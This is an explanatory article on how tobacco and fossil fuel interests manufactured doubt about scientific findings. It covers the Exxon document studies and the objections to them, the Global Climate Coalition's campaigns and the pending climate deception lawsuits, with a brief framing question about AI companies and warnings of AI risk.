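# How industry and think tanks manufactured doubt about climate change, and how to recognise the same about AI risk

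## What manufactured doubt is, and what happened in the climate case

Manufactured doubt is public uncertainty about a danger, created deliberately to delay action. Tobacco companies made the method famous in the 1950s. From 1989 on, fossil fuel companies, their trade associations, some US think tanks and a few scientists used it against climate science. Sociologists call this network the climate countermovement. Its members could delay action without persuading climatologists, as long as legislators and voters believed that climatologists still disagreed. More recently, some researchers have asked whether AI companies could use the same method against warnings of catastrophe from advanced AI.

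The historian Robert Proctor coined the word "agnotology" for the study of ignorance, including ignorance that people create and maintain. The MIT Press Reader's *How Industry Weaponizes Science and Sows Doubt to Serve Their Agenda* lists decoy research among the tobacco industry's tactics. Decoy research draws attention away from the critical question by studying side questions. These studies can be sound, which is part of why the subject is difficult.

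### Sincere doubt and its uses

Doubt is a normal part of science, so an investigator needs a way to tell it from manufactured doubt. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, distinguishes the two by purpose. He calls doubt intellectual scepticism when people voice it to understand a matter better, and politicised scepticism when they voice it in public to get some other result, such as a weaker law or a safer budget. Baum concedes that the distinction isn't always clear, since one statement can serve both purposes. The wording also doesn't show the motive, because two people can say the same thing about clouds and warming, one to improve a model and the other to stop a bill.

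The hard case is the sincere scientist whose work someone else exploits. Wilhelm Hueper of the US National Cancer Institute showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The tobacco industry's research committee supported his work because evidence of any other cause of lung cancer helped obscure the role of cigarettes.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) presents a computer model of how far this can go without a single dishonest study. Scientists choose between two options. Option A works half the time. Option B works slightly more often, with probability 0.5 + ε, but nobody knows that at the start. Each round, the scientists who favour B try it *n* times, share the outcome with their contacts and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Policy makers start out sceptical of B and run no trials, but they listen to some of the scientists.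 A propagandist sees every result and sends the policy makers only those in which B happened to do badly.

Small studies of a small effect often go wrong by luck. If B works 55% of the time and each study has ten trials, the binomial formula gives about a 26% chance of fewer than five successes, so twenty scientists testing B hand the propagandist roughly five usable results a round. In many of the simulations the scientists settled on the truth while the policy makers became nearly certain of the falsehood. Weatherall and colleagues describe a tug of war. On average a policy maker's confidence in B moves from one round to the next as

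B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t),

where the scientists' pull, Y_S, is always above 1 and the propagandist's, Y_P, always below 1. When the product falls below 1, a long scientific debate leaves the public worse informed. Bigger studies weaken the propagandist (at 1,000 trials each, fewer than one in a thousand would mislead), and so does consulting more scientists. Hiring more scientists often makes things worse if policy makers keep listening to the same few, because the propagandist then has more flukes to choose from.

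In another version, a journalist replaces the propagandist and reports one result for each side every round. The policy makers still approach the truth, but much more slowly. The journalist's reporting is an example of false balance, which is news coverage that gives two sides equal weight when the evidence or expert opinion favours one.

A simulation cannot establish what happened in any real dispute, as its makers acknowledge, but it changes what an investigator should look for. A campaign can use the work of honest scientists, so the investigator should focus less on whether the scientists were honest than on who picked the results that the public saw, and why.

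### The tobacco strategy

In December 1952 *Reader's Digest*, then the world's highest-circulation magazine, ran an article called "Cancer by the Carton". A year later researchers reported that mice painted with cigarette tar developed tumours. In mid-December 1953 the heads of the big US cigarette companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. (Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to the 14th, PBS's *A Council of War* to the 15th.) According to PBS, the firm treated the link to cancer as "a serious problem of public relations" in a memo of 24 December.

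John Hill, who ran the firm, distrusted advertising for this job because people know that advertisers have something to sell, whereas scientists had a reputation for impartiality. As Allan Brandt recounts in *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century*, Hill and his staff also rejected personal attacks on researchers and blanket assurances of safety. They looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, distrusted statistical methods, or had another theory of what causes cancer.

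The companies then set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, one floor below Hill & Knowlton's offices. In January 1954 they published a "Frank Statement" in 448 newspapers. It said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities disagreed and that there was no proof against cigarettes, and it pledged money for more research under independent scientists. The pledge was clever because a company that asks for more research sounds responsible, and on a question of probabilities there is always more research to do. In 1959 the committee's scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. The industry reported spending more than $300 million through the committee over some forty years.

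The tobacco companies publicly said they were funding impartial science. Tobacco Tactics shows that the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers privately noted in 1958 that almost none of the funded projects dealt directly with smoking and lung cancer. A tobacco executive stated the aim as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo, which Teagarden (2018) quotes in a summary of the book *Merchants of Doubt*.

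The tobacco industry may not have been the first to manufacture doubt. The sugar industry set up a research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* records that its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, moved to the tobacco committee in 1954. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods. Either way, people who moved between industries took their skills with them.

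### From cigarettes to climate

*Merchants of Doubt*, by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway (2010), is the best-known history of the field. It follows a handful of physicists through disputes over smoking, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. The introduction, reprinted by Truthout, names the two most persistent. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, directed a programme from 1979 to 1985 that distributed $45 million from the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds for biomedical research, partly to cultivate expert witnesses. S. Fred Singer, a pioneer of weather satellites, co-wrote an attack on the Environmental Protection Agency's findings about second-hand smoke. The Tobacco Institute, a trade body, paid for the attack through a think tank.

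Both men had ties to the George C. Marshall Institute, a Washington think tank whose founders wanted to defend Ronald Reagan's missile shield. In 1989 Seitz and two fellow physicists, Robert Jastrow and William Nierenberg, wrote a report for the institute that questioned the evidence for global warming, and the White House invited them to brief its staff. Oreskes and Conway describe a layered argument about ozone loss: it was not real, or it was trivial, or volcanoes had caused it. The people who made that argument first denied any global warming, then called it natural, and finally said that humans could adapt.

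Oreskes and Conway portray Cold Warriors who saw regulation as a step towards socialism and could not accept evidence that markets had failed. They do not think money was the main motive. Singer, one of these Cold Warriors, claimed the reverse, accusing the agency's scientists of bending the evidence to expand government.

Other historians broadly accepted the account, with reservations. In Hamblin, Weart and colleagues' *Roundtable Review of Merchants of Doubt* (2011), Spencer Weart called the book a convincing prosecutor's case but not a general history of denial. Mark Carey objected that it focused on the political pressures behind the doubters and neglected those that shape ordinary science. The most serious challenge came from Nierenberg's son Nicolas. With two co-authors, he disputed the claim that his father had slanted a 1983 National Academy report on climate, and argued that Nierenberg's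 views had matched those of the other scientists on the panel. Weart thought it reasonable to infer that Nierenberg had slanted the report, but granted that the book could not prove he did so deliberately. In their reply, Oreskes and Conway agreed that the science had contained legitimate uncertainties. The book gives stronger evidence of who worked together, and for whom, than of Nierenberg's motives.

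### What scientists knew in 1988, 1995 and 2001

Whether a given doubt was fair depends on its date. Something a careful scientist could say in 1989 might be indefensible by 2002.

In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress that the greenhouse effect was already detectable and was changing the climate. The same year two United Nations bodies founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the evidence. Its first report, in 1990, is the closest thing to an official record of what scientists agreed on at the time. According to a column by Donella Meadows, the panel said it was certain that human emissions were raising the concentration of greenhouse gases and that this would warm the Earth further. But the IPCC's *Policymakers Summary* also listed large gaps in the understanding of clouds, oceans and ice sheets, and said that unequivocal detection of the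 effect was unlikely for a decade or more. A scientist could therefore think Hansen had spoken too soon without contradicting the IPCC, but could not deny that added carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Since some doubt was reasonable, an investigator who wants to fault the Marshall Institute's 1989 report has to examine what it claimed and whom it was for, not just whether it expressed doubt.

In 1995, five years later, the IPCC did report detecting a human influence on the climate. Part of the evidence was a "fingerprint" of greenhouse gases. Measurements showed the lower atmosphere warming and the stratosphere cooling, which is what happens when greenhouse gases trap heat below, whereas a brighter sun would warm both. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", and added that many uncertainties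 remained. According to the National Center for Science Education, delegates in Madrid haggled over the wording until past midnight, before the panel's chair, Bert Bolin, proposed "discernible". Scientists could still argue in good faith about how large the human influence was, but they could no longer say that there was no evidence of it.

Critics then attacked the procedure. In a June 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article, Seitz accused Ben Santer, lead author of the key chapter, of altering the text to deceive policy makers and the public. Singer followed with a letter alleging political tampering. Santer had changed the text in response to reviewers' comments, as the panel's rules required. Bolin replied that the accusers had not checked with anyone involved.

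In its third report, published in 2001, the IPCC judged that most of the warming of the previous fifty years was likely due to greenhouse gases, and defined "likely" as a chance of 66 to 90%. A dissenter could still reasonably argue that natural causes had done more. There was also wide scope for dispute over how much warming was to come, how it would affect particular regions and what to do about it. But by then it was false to claim that scientists had no idea whether humans were involved.

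### Who took part, and when

Companies had the most to lose, and some employed their own researchers. Trade coalitions such as the Global Climate Coalition let competitors speak jointly and kept their individual brands out of the argument. Think tanks such as the Heartland Institute used donations to produce reports, hold conferences and supply experts to the evening news. Some of their donors gave openly. Others used donor-advised funds, which are charities that pass money on under their own name, so the recipient's records do not show who gave it. Political spending by groups that don't have to name their donors is called dark money.

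Others involved were contrarian scientists, people with scientific credentials who publicly reject the main findings of climate science, whether or not they are sincere. Public relations firms planned the messages and sometimes arranged who would deliver them. They might set up a front group, which claims to be independent but serves its sponsor, or pay for activity that looks like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens, known as astroturfing.

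No single organisation directed these actors, and they had different goals. Oil companies were protecting their product, while a free-market think tank might have opposed carbon limits even without oil money.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Hansen testifies to Congress; the IPCC begins work |
| 1989 | The Marshall Institute questions the evidence for warming; companies form the Global Climate Coalition |
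| 1990 | The IPCC expects further warming but no clear detection for a decade or more |
| 1995–96 | The IPCC finds a "discernible" human influence; Seitz and Singer attack Santer's chapter |
| 1997 | Governments agree the Kyoto Protocol, with binding emission targets for rich countries |
| 2001 | The IPCC attributes most recent warming to greenhouse gases; President George W. Bush rejects Kyoto |
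| 2009–10 | The US House passes a bill to cap emissions; it dies in the Senate |
| 2015 | Governments adopt the Paris Agreement |
| 2017 | President Trump announces that the US will leave it |
| 2021 | The US rejoins; the IPCC calls human-caused warming unequivocal |
| 2025–26 | President Trump orders a second withdrawal, which takes effect in January 2026 |

### The questions to ask, in order

To show that doubt was manufactured, an investigator has to establish both that people produced it and that they meant to delay action, and no single finding establishes both. The tobacco papers are so damaging because they show that the people who had the knowledge also made the plan and the payments. Taken alone, each of the following has an innocent explanation.

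1. **What did the sponsors know, and when?** An internal memo may record one employee's opinion, and a company can accept that a risk exists while honestly disputing its size.
2. **Who organised?** Rival firms coordinate through trade associations on tax, tariffs and safety rules all the time, and it is usually legal.
3. **Who paid?** Money often follows opinions that people already held. Hueper did not discover the dangers of asbestos to please cigarette makers.
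4. **Who spoke?** Speakers from outside the field deserve extra checking, especially if they turn up in one unrelated dispute after another. But outsiders are sometimes right.
5. **Whom did the message reach?** Wide coverage may reflect nothing more than reporters' habit of quoting two sides.
6. **What changed?** This is the hardest to answer. Weatherall and colleagues point out that smoking was part of everyday life, for doctors and legislators too, and that the industry gave heavily to politicians, so regulation might have come slowly even without the doubt. Climate policy, which touches the price of nearly everything, had at least as many other reasons to stall.

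## Establishing what the companies knew and what they planned to say

A company that gets the science wrong in public may be mistaken. To show bad faith, an investigator has to find that people at the company had privately accepted what it was publicly calling doubtful. The strongest test compares internal papers with public statements. A contradiction counts only if both come from the same company and concern the same point, and if the private knowledge came first. Some well-known comparisons from the oil industry fail one of these conditions.

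Even when a company's public statements clearly contradict its own research, the cause may be carelessness, since its scientists and advertising staff don't always talk to each other. Planning documents can help show whether the contradiction was deliberate, because sponsors sometimes wrote in them what they wanted the public to believe.

ExxonMobil has left the fullest record. In 2015 the newsroom Inside Climate News, and separately a Columbia University team with the *Los Angeles Times*, published internal Exxon papers on climate research from the late 1970s onwards. ExxonMobil (2015) denied suppressing anything and pointed to more than 50 peer-reviewed publications by its scientists and to their work for the IPCC. It conceded only that its past membership of coalitions against "ineffective climate policies" exposed it to criticism. It also posted internal papers and challenged critics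 to read everything.

### A comparison of 187 documents

Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes were researchers at Harvard, and Oreskes had co-written *Merchants of Doubt*. Their 2017 paper, *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared 187 documents from Exxon, Mobil and the company they formed when they merged in 1999. For the companies' public statements, it used 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces, which ran in the *New York Times* between 1989 and 2004.

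They read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of each document, and as much of the rest as they needed. Then they coded every passage relevant to whether global warming is real and human-caused. A passage could accept this explicitly, accept it by implication (a paper on burying carbon dioxide takes the problem for granted), take no position, or express doubt. They used these codes to assign each document one overall position: acceptance, doubt, a mixture of the two, or none. They did the same for two other claims, that warming is serious and that people can do something about it.

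Some doubt was fair at the time, so they excused documents dated 1990 or earlier for doubting that the Earth was warming, and documents dated 1995 or earlier for doubting the human role. By their reading, the IPCC first accepted the warming in 1990 and the human role in 1995.

One of the two coders coded all the documents, and both independently coded a random sample of 36. They agreed on the overall position 89% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.85.

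| Kind of document | Number | Number with a position | Share of those accepting human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and pamphlets | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed doubt. A few debatable codings would not easily explain the contrast with the scientific papers. Even if a third of those 21 should have been coded as accepting, the accepting share would rise only to 38%, still less than half the share among the papers.

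The 80% for internal documents depends much more heavily on the filter, because all but two of them predate the IPCC's 1990 report. Without the filter, the share that plainly accepts human-caused warming drops to 17%, and 61% combine acceptance with doubt. A 1982 Exxon briefing is typical of that combination. Its writers saw no unambiguous evidence that the Earth was warming and did not expect any before 1995, but their best estimate was that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would raise the average temperature by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Both statements were reasonable in 1982, because the physics of warming was better established than the measurements of it.

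Exxon's staff believed roughly what careful scientists elsewhere believed, uncertainties included, so the 80% does not mean that four in five memos called global warming a proven fact. Supran and Oreskes agree, and they also found that the company had contributed to climate science and had not suppressed it.

The advertorials mostly presented the uncertainties. In 1997, the year of the Kyoto negotiations, Mobil wrote, "We still don't know what role man-made greenhouse gases might play." In 2000 ExxonMobil ran an advertorial called "Unsettled Science" with a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea. Lloyd Keigwin, the oceanographer whose data it used, called this "very misleading" because temperatures in one part of the Atlantic cannot represent those of the whole planet.

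The two kinds of writing also had very different audiences. The median peer-reviewed paper had 21 citations, while the newspaper had millions of readers. Between 1972 and 2001, the company bought space in the newspaper every Thursday, at about $31,000 a time in 2016 dollars.

Some of Exxon's papers are also evidence about its intent. A 1978 memo mentioned the "great public relations value" of doing climate research. In 1980 the company drew up a communications plan for opinion leaders outside science, and by 1988–89 the plan included an instruction to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the scientific conclusions. This makes it less likely that Exxon was merely careless, though emphasising a real uncertainty is not the same as inventing one.

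### ExxonMobil's objections

In a statement on the study's release, ExxonMobil called it "inaccurate and preposterous" and the work of activists who wanted money from the company's shareholders. The company said its statements had always matched its understanding of the science, and claimed that the two researchers had withdrawn an earlier accusation that it hid research. Oreskes and Supran replied in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017) that they had never made that accusation.

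ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) sets out the company's wider complaint, tracing a coordinated campaign to a 2012 meeting of activists and lawyers in La Jolla, California. Parts of it are accurate. In 2015 Oreskes had tweeted that "of course" Exxon had deliberately misled the public. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which helped pay for the study, had also told state attorneys general of its concerns about the company. These are good reasons for someone else to check the coding, but they don't show that any document was miscoded.

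Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor whom ExxonMobil paid to review the study, and Vijay Swarup, a company vice president, made more specific criticisms. Swarup published his in a comment in the same journal in 2020.

According to Inside Climate News' *Exxon Turns to Academia to Try to Discredit Harvard Research*, Swarup objected that the study covered a tiny fraction of Mobil's advertorials, and that the environmental group Greenpeace had picked them. In a 2020 addendum, Supran and Oreskes responded by searching the newspaper's archive much more widely, and found 1,448 advertisements dating back to 1924. Most dealt with other subjects. From 1989 to 2004, 39 took a position on human-caused warming, and 72% of these expressed doubt, which was lower than the 81% in the first study but still a majority. Across all years, 61 took a position, and 51% of them expressed doubt. The company's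 line changed from 2005, when most of its advertorials accepted the problem, if only by implication.

The objection that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999 is more serious. The internal papers came overwhelmingly from Exxon, and the advertorials before the merger came from Mobil. If Exxon's scientists knew something and Mobil's advertising contradicted it, neither company contradicted itself. Supran and Oreskes (2020) responded in *Reply to Comment* that their citations named the company behind each advertorial and that the merged firm inherited responsibility for both. That may settle who is liable, but the headline percentages pool the two companies, so they don't show which company knew what.

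New documents give better evidence of what Mobil knew. In a 1983 status report, Mobil's staff wrote that a doubling of carbon dioxide could warm the world by 3 to 6°F, while stressing "considerable scientific uncertainty". They warned that public alarm might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In the early 1990s Mobil gave $25,000 a year to an ocean and climate laboratory at Columbia, partly so that it could join the debate over regulation. Mobil clearly understood the theory and had access to good scientists. It is harder to tell from a status report and a grant proposal how far its managers believed those scientists.

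Neuendorf's main criticism was that the investigators did the coding themselves. She argued that coders should not know what a study is trying to find, according to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*. She is right that this is a weakness, and the high agreement score doesn't remove it, because two people who share a hypothesis can agree and both be wrong. But Supran and Oreskes note that ExxonMobil has not disputed the coding of any of the 187 documents, which it could easily have done.

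She also objected that the study has no data on how the public received the advertorials. This is true, and it limits what "misled" can mean here, because the study is evidence of what the companies published, not of what readers came to believe.

Each side has accused the other of hiding its interests. Supran and Oreskes complain that Swarup said Neuendorf did her review at ExxonMobil's request but didn't mention her fee. Neuendorf disclosed the payment at the start of her paper, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*.

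The case against ExxonMobil, the merged company, withstands these objections best. Between 2000 and 2004, it expressed doubt in 12 of the 16 advertorials that took a position, while its scientists were publishing papers that took human-caused warming as given. Haroon Kheshgi, its principal climate scientist, helped to write the IPCC's 2001 summary, which attributed most recent warming to greenhouse gases. In 2002 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in a speech that ExxonMobil did not believe anyone had demonstrated the link between fossil fuels and warming. Raymond may have sincerely disagreed with Kheshgi, but he was speaking for the whole company, and his statement did not reflect the views of the scientists it employed to study the question.

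### Scoring Exxon's forecasts

Coding text always involves judgement, but Exxon's papers also contained graphs and tables of projected temperatures, which outsiders can check against measured temperatures. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, *Science*, 2023) collected every available projection that company scientists recorded between 1977 and 2003. Some came from the company's own models and others from outside researchers.

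They tested the projections in two ways. The first compared projected warming over time with the warming that followed. The second compared projected and observed warming for a given change in the heat-trapping effect of the gases, so that a poor guess about future emissions would not make a sound climate model look inaccurate. Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate, depending on the comparison. On average, the company's scientists projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, about the same as independent scientists did.

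They also gave each projection a skill score, which measures how much better it did than a forecast of no change:

skill = 1 − (error of the projection ÷ error of a forecast of no change)

Suppose the world warms by 0.20°C per decade and a model projected 0.25°C. The model's error is 0.05°C and the error from assuming no change is 0.20°C, so the skill score is 1 − 0.05/0.20, or 75%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and one less accurate than assuming no change scores below zero. The company's projections averaged 67 to 75%, while those James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored 38 to 66%.

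In a conference summary of the work, Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes (2023) add that Exxon's scientists correctly dismissed the idea of a coming ice age and predicted when human-caused warming would become detectable. The scientists also made a reasonable estimate of how much carbon the world could emit and still keep warming below 2°C.

Supran called the results the "nail-in-the-coffin" of the company's defence in a 2023 press release from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew*. That goes too far, because nobody in 1982 could have known that the projections would turn out well, and a high score measures how accurate a forecast was, not how confident the forecasters were. But luck is an unlikely explanation, because the projections agreed closely with those of outside scientists.

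ExxonMobil's spokesman answered that people who say "Exxon knew" have drawn the wrong conclusion. The company had earlier argued that its researchers' views mirrored those of scientists everywhere. Most of what its scientists knew was in journals, so this is a fair reply to the charge that the company kept its knowledge secret, but a poor one to the charge that it contradicted that knowledge in public. In 2013, when the company's own projections had been performing well for decades, its chief executive, Rex Tillerson, told an audience that ExxonMobil had examined climate models and found them "not competent".

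There is less documentary evidence for similar claims about what other companies knew. Supran and colleagues report that the main US oil trade association had been aware of the danger since at least the 1950s, and the coal industry since at least the 1960s. Part of the evidence about the oil association is that the physicist Edward Teller warned it in person in 1959, which does not show that it accepted the warning.

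### Plans to change what people believed

The best-known planning papers come from trade groups and a political consultant, not from Exxon's laboratories. In 1991 coal and electricity interests set up the Information Council on the Environment and tested advertisements in the small cities of Flagstaff, Arizona; Bowling Green, Kentucky; and Fargo, North Dakota. The planners' stated strategy was to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)". They targeted older, less educated men and younger women on low incomes. In one advertisement, they asked why Minneapolis was getting colder if the Earth was getting warmer. The plans leaked, the *New York Times* reported on them that July, and the campaign ended without going national.

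The plan is strong evidence of the sponsors' purpose, because someone trying to inform the public has no obvious reason to target the people least likely to know better, and one city's weather doesn't show whether the planet is warming. The sponsors could have pointed out that in 1991 the IPCC itself did not yet claim to have detected a human effect, but that doesn't explain those choices. The plan is little evidence of influence, since so few people saw the advertisements.

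In 1995 the technical committee of the Global Climate Coalition, the main industry group against emission limits, drafted a primer on climate science for the coalition's members. Lenny Bernstein, a Mobil scientist, took a leading part. The drafters wrote that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect "cannot be denied". They also reviewed the contrarians' theories, such as the idea that changes in the sun explain the warming, and found that these offered no convincing arguments against the standard account. In 2009 Andrew Revkin reported in the *New York Times* that the coalition's operating committee had asked the drafters to drop the section on those theories.

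The primer is less conclusive than many accounts suggest, because its drafters also thought that claims to have already detected a human influence were unjustified. They had not privately accepted everything the coalition disputed. Revkin contrasted the primer with a background paper in which the coalition told legislators and journalists that the role of greenhouse gases was "not well understood", but the coalition circulated that paper in the early 1990s, before the primer existed. To show that the coalition contradicted its own experts, an investigator needs statements from 1996 or later. The deletion is still revealing, because the coalition's leaders had a rebuttal of the contrarians and chose not to pass it on to their members.

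In April 1998, a few months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, a group met at the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main US trade association, to draft a communications plan. Its members came from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity firm Southern Company and several think tanks, including the Marshall Institute. They defined victory as the point when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science, those uncertainties are part of the conventional wisdom, news coverage reflects "balance", and supporters of Kyoto appear out of touch with reality. To achieve this, they proposed to recruit and train five scientists with no long history in the public debate.

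The *New York Times* obtained the plan and published its contents that month. People in the industry confirmed it was genuine but said it was tentative and not yet approved. So the document shows what this group wanted, but an investigator has to establish separately which parts anyone paid for and carried out.

A sincere sceptic might also want citizens to appreciate uncertainty, so that part of the definition of victory proves little by itself. It is harder to see why a sincere sceptic would settle on the conclusion before recruiting the scientists, as the group did. Nothing in the definition depended on what further research might find.

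The pollster Frank Luntz was blunter in a 2002 memo to Republican politicians. He wrote that voters thought scientists still disagreed about global warming and would change their views if they came to think otherwise. He therefore advised Republicans to keep the lack of certainty at the centre of the argument, while conceding that the scientific debate was "closing [against us] but not yet closed". The memo is evidence about political strategy, not about what any company knew. In 2019 Luntz told a committee of Senate Democrats that he had been wrong, and asked people to stop using the memo.

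### How the papers come to light

How each document became public affects how far an investigator can generalise from it. The 1991, 1998 and 2002 papers were leaked, and people leak what is damaging but rarely include memos in which a colleague objected. The coalition's primer surfaced in a lawsuit carmakers brought against California's emission rules. Lawyers in such a case can demand whole files, but only on matters relevant to the dispute. Journalists pieced together the Exxon collection from archives and former employees, and the company then released papers it thought would help its defence.

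The Exxon collection is less one-sided than this might suggest. Of the 32 internal documents in the 2017 study, Inside Climate News had published 28 and ExxonMobil had posted 22, so most were available from both. The bigger gap is in the dates, since only four of the internal documents that take a position on human-caused warming are from 1989 to 2004, when the advertorials appeared. Outsiders know very little about what ExxonMobil's executives wrote in 2000, compared with what Exxon's staff wrote to each other in 1982. For the later years, Supran and Oreskes had to rely mainly on the scientists' published papers.

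A memo may also represent only its author's view. The most quoted line from the Exxon papers, a prediction of "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050", comes from a 1979 study by a summer intern, Steve Knisely. He was summarising what he called the most widely held theory, and he also warned of "great uncertainty" in the models. On its own, the line is weak evidence of what the company believed. The presentation that the Exxon scientist James Black gave to the corporation's management committee in 1978 is better evidence, because it establishes that the people in charge heard about the projected warming. An investigator would still want to know what they decided afterwards.

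### The lawsuits

US states, cities and counties have used this evidence to sue oil companies for deceiving the public. ExxonMobil won the best-known early case in December 2019, when a New York judge ruled after a trial that the state had not proved the company misled investors about how it accounted for the cost of future climate rules. The judge stressed that this was a securities case, not a climate case, so the ruling did not address whether the company had misled the public about the science.

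That question is central to a newer group of lawsuits, and the US Supreme Court is considering whether they can continue. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, want ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor to help pay the local costs of climate change. Colorado's highest court let the case proceed in 2025, and the companies appealed. The justices heard arguments on 5 October 2026. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the result.

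The companies argue that state courts should not decide a dispute about worldwide emissions. *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (Thakore and Kim, 2026) reports that the Trump administration took their side. The justices seemed reluctant to find that the Constitution forbids such suits but doubted whether the suits could be sustained, according to Law360's *Justices Unsure Climate Lawsuits Are A Constitutional Matter*. In *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, Ford (2026) thought the outcome was open. Because Justice Samuel Alito had recused himself, the remaining eight justices could tie, which would let the Colorado ruling stand without binding courts elsewhere. The case was still undecided on 26 October, according to Resilience's *U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether climate suits can go forward* (2026).

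The justices will decide only whether Boulder may try to prove that the companies deceived people. If it may, its lawyers can demand internal papers from the years of the advertorials, a period the existing archives barely cover.

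## Reconstructing an industry coalition: the Global Climate Coalition

Fossil fuel companies did much of their campaigning jointly, so one company's papers show only part of it. The largest US group formed for this purpose was the Global Climate Coalition, which lasted from 1989 to the winter of 2001–02. The fullest history is *Advocating inaction*, by the sociologist Robert Brulle (2022), which draws on tax returns, membership lists, 842 press mentions, eighteen submissions to Congress and a few interviews. Brulle openly wants governments to overcome this kind of opposition, but he acknowledges the gaps in his evidence.

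### Members, money and control

The National Association of Manufacturers, a lobby for US industry, started the coalition in June 1989 with sixteen organisations. They were reacting to James Hansen's testimony the summer before. They had also just seen the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the ozone layer, force cuts on chemical companies. Membership peaked at 79 in June 1991. That autumn the coalition became a separate organisation, because only recognised non-profits could take part in the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro.

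On average, oil and gas made up 15% of the coalition's members and were not the largest group. Electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up about 45%. But membership shares don't measure influence well. The American Petroleum Institute (API) was a single member that represented every major oil company, and one of its senior executives, William O'Keefe, later chaired the coalition. The coalition's first executive director, John Shlaes, came from the utilities' trade association. According to *The Global Climate Coalition* (2019), a report on the coalition's papers by the watchdog group Climate Investigations Center, Mobil and a coal-burning utility co-chaired the committee that shaped the coalition's scientific claims.

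Membership in the coalition cost between $2,500 and $10,000 a year in 1994. Even the top rate was less than Mobil paid for one of its advertorials. The coalition's income rose from just over $400,000 in 1994 to $1.7 million in 1997.

Members of the Global Climate Coalition shared work that each company would otherwise have had to do alone. The coalition spent about 30% of its committee budget from 1994 to 1996 on following the IPCC, sending company scientists to meetings and circulating summaries. Members could also speak under the coalition's name. At the UN climate conference in Geneva in July 1996, 28 people registered as coalition delegates, and another 17 from member companies registered with eight other organisations. The Climate Investigations Center treats them all as a single lobby registered under several names. That may be right, but companies often belong to several trade associations,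 and each association could send its own delegates.

### Contesting the science

Brulle sorts the coalition's work into four activities, the first of which was disputing climate science. The most notorious example was its 1996 attack on Ben Santer and his chapter of the IPCC report. The coalition launched the attack in a nine-page memo, "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'", weeks before Frederick Seitz's *Wall Street Journal* article. A trade newsletter, *Energy Daily*, reported the memo's contents on 22 May, and the *Washington Times* followed two days later. The coalition also sent a memorandum to Congress and the White House, according to *Hot Politics*, an article supporting the charge from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank.

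In the memo, the coalition compared the October 1995 draft with the published chapter and alleged that Santer had removed doubts without authority. On the question of when scientists would be able to attribute climate change to humans unambiguously, the draft had said, "We do not know." The published version did leave out that answer, along with a concluding summary.

In *Revisions to Chapter 8*, a message to his fellow authors, Santer (1996) explained both changes. He had cut the summary because no other chapter had one, and had moved about half of its content elsewhere. The passage that replaced "We do not know" still included the caveat that few scientists would claim completely unambiguous attribution, but *Energy Daily* had stopped quoting just before it. The October draft had already concluded that the results "point towards a human influence on climate", so the revisions had not changed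 the conclusion.

The procedural complaint had slightly more merit, because the IPCC's rules were less clear than Santer had claimed. In *The 1995 IPCC Report*, Paul Edwards and Stephen Schneider (1997) found that the rules neither allowed nor prohibited changes after governments had accepted a chapter. They still concluded that Santer had broken no rule, since a co-chairman had authorised the changes and none of the 96 governments at Madrid had objected. Schneider was not a neutral judge, as he was an IPCC scientist and had signed Santer's public reply, but he and Edwards conceded that the panel's procedures were flawed. An editorial in *Nature* called the coalition's analysis politically motivated and mostly false, but acknowledged that the edits might have subtly favoured the report's conclusions.

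An honest critic could have raised all this with the IPCC as a question about its rules, but the coalition gave the press an accusation of "cleansing" shortly before the Geneva conference. The accusation didn't sway the negotiators. Governments at Geneva endorsed the IPCC report, and the US delegation quoted it at length when announcing that it would now support binding targets. A former IPCC official told Brulle that the attack had been "totally ineffective".

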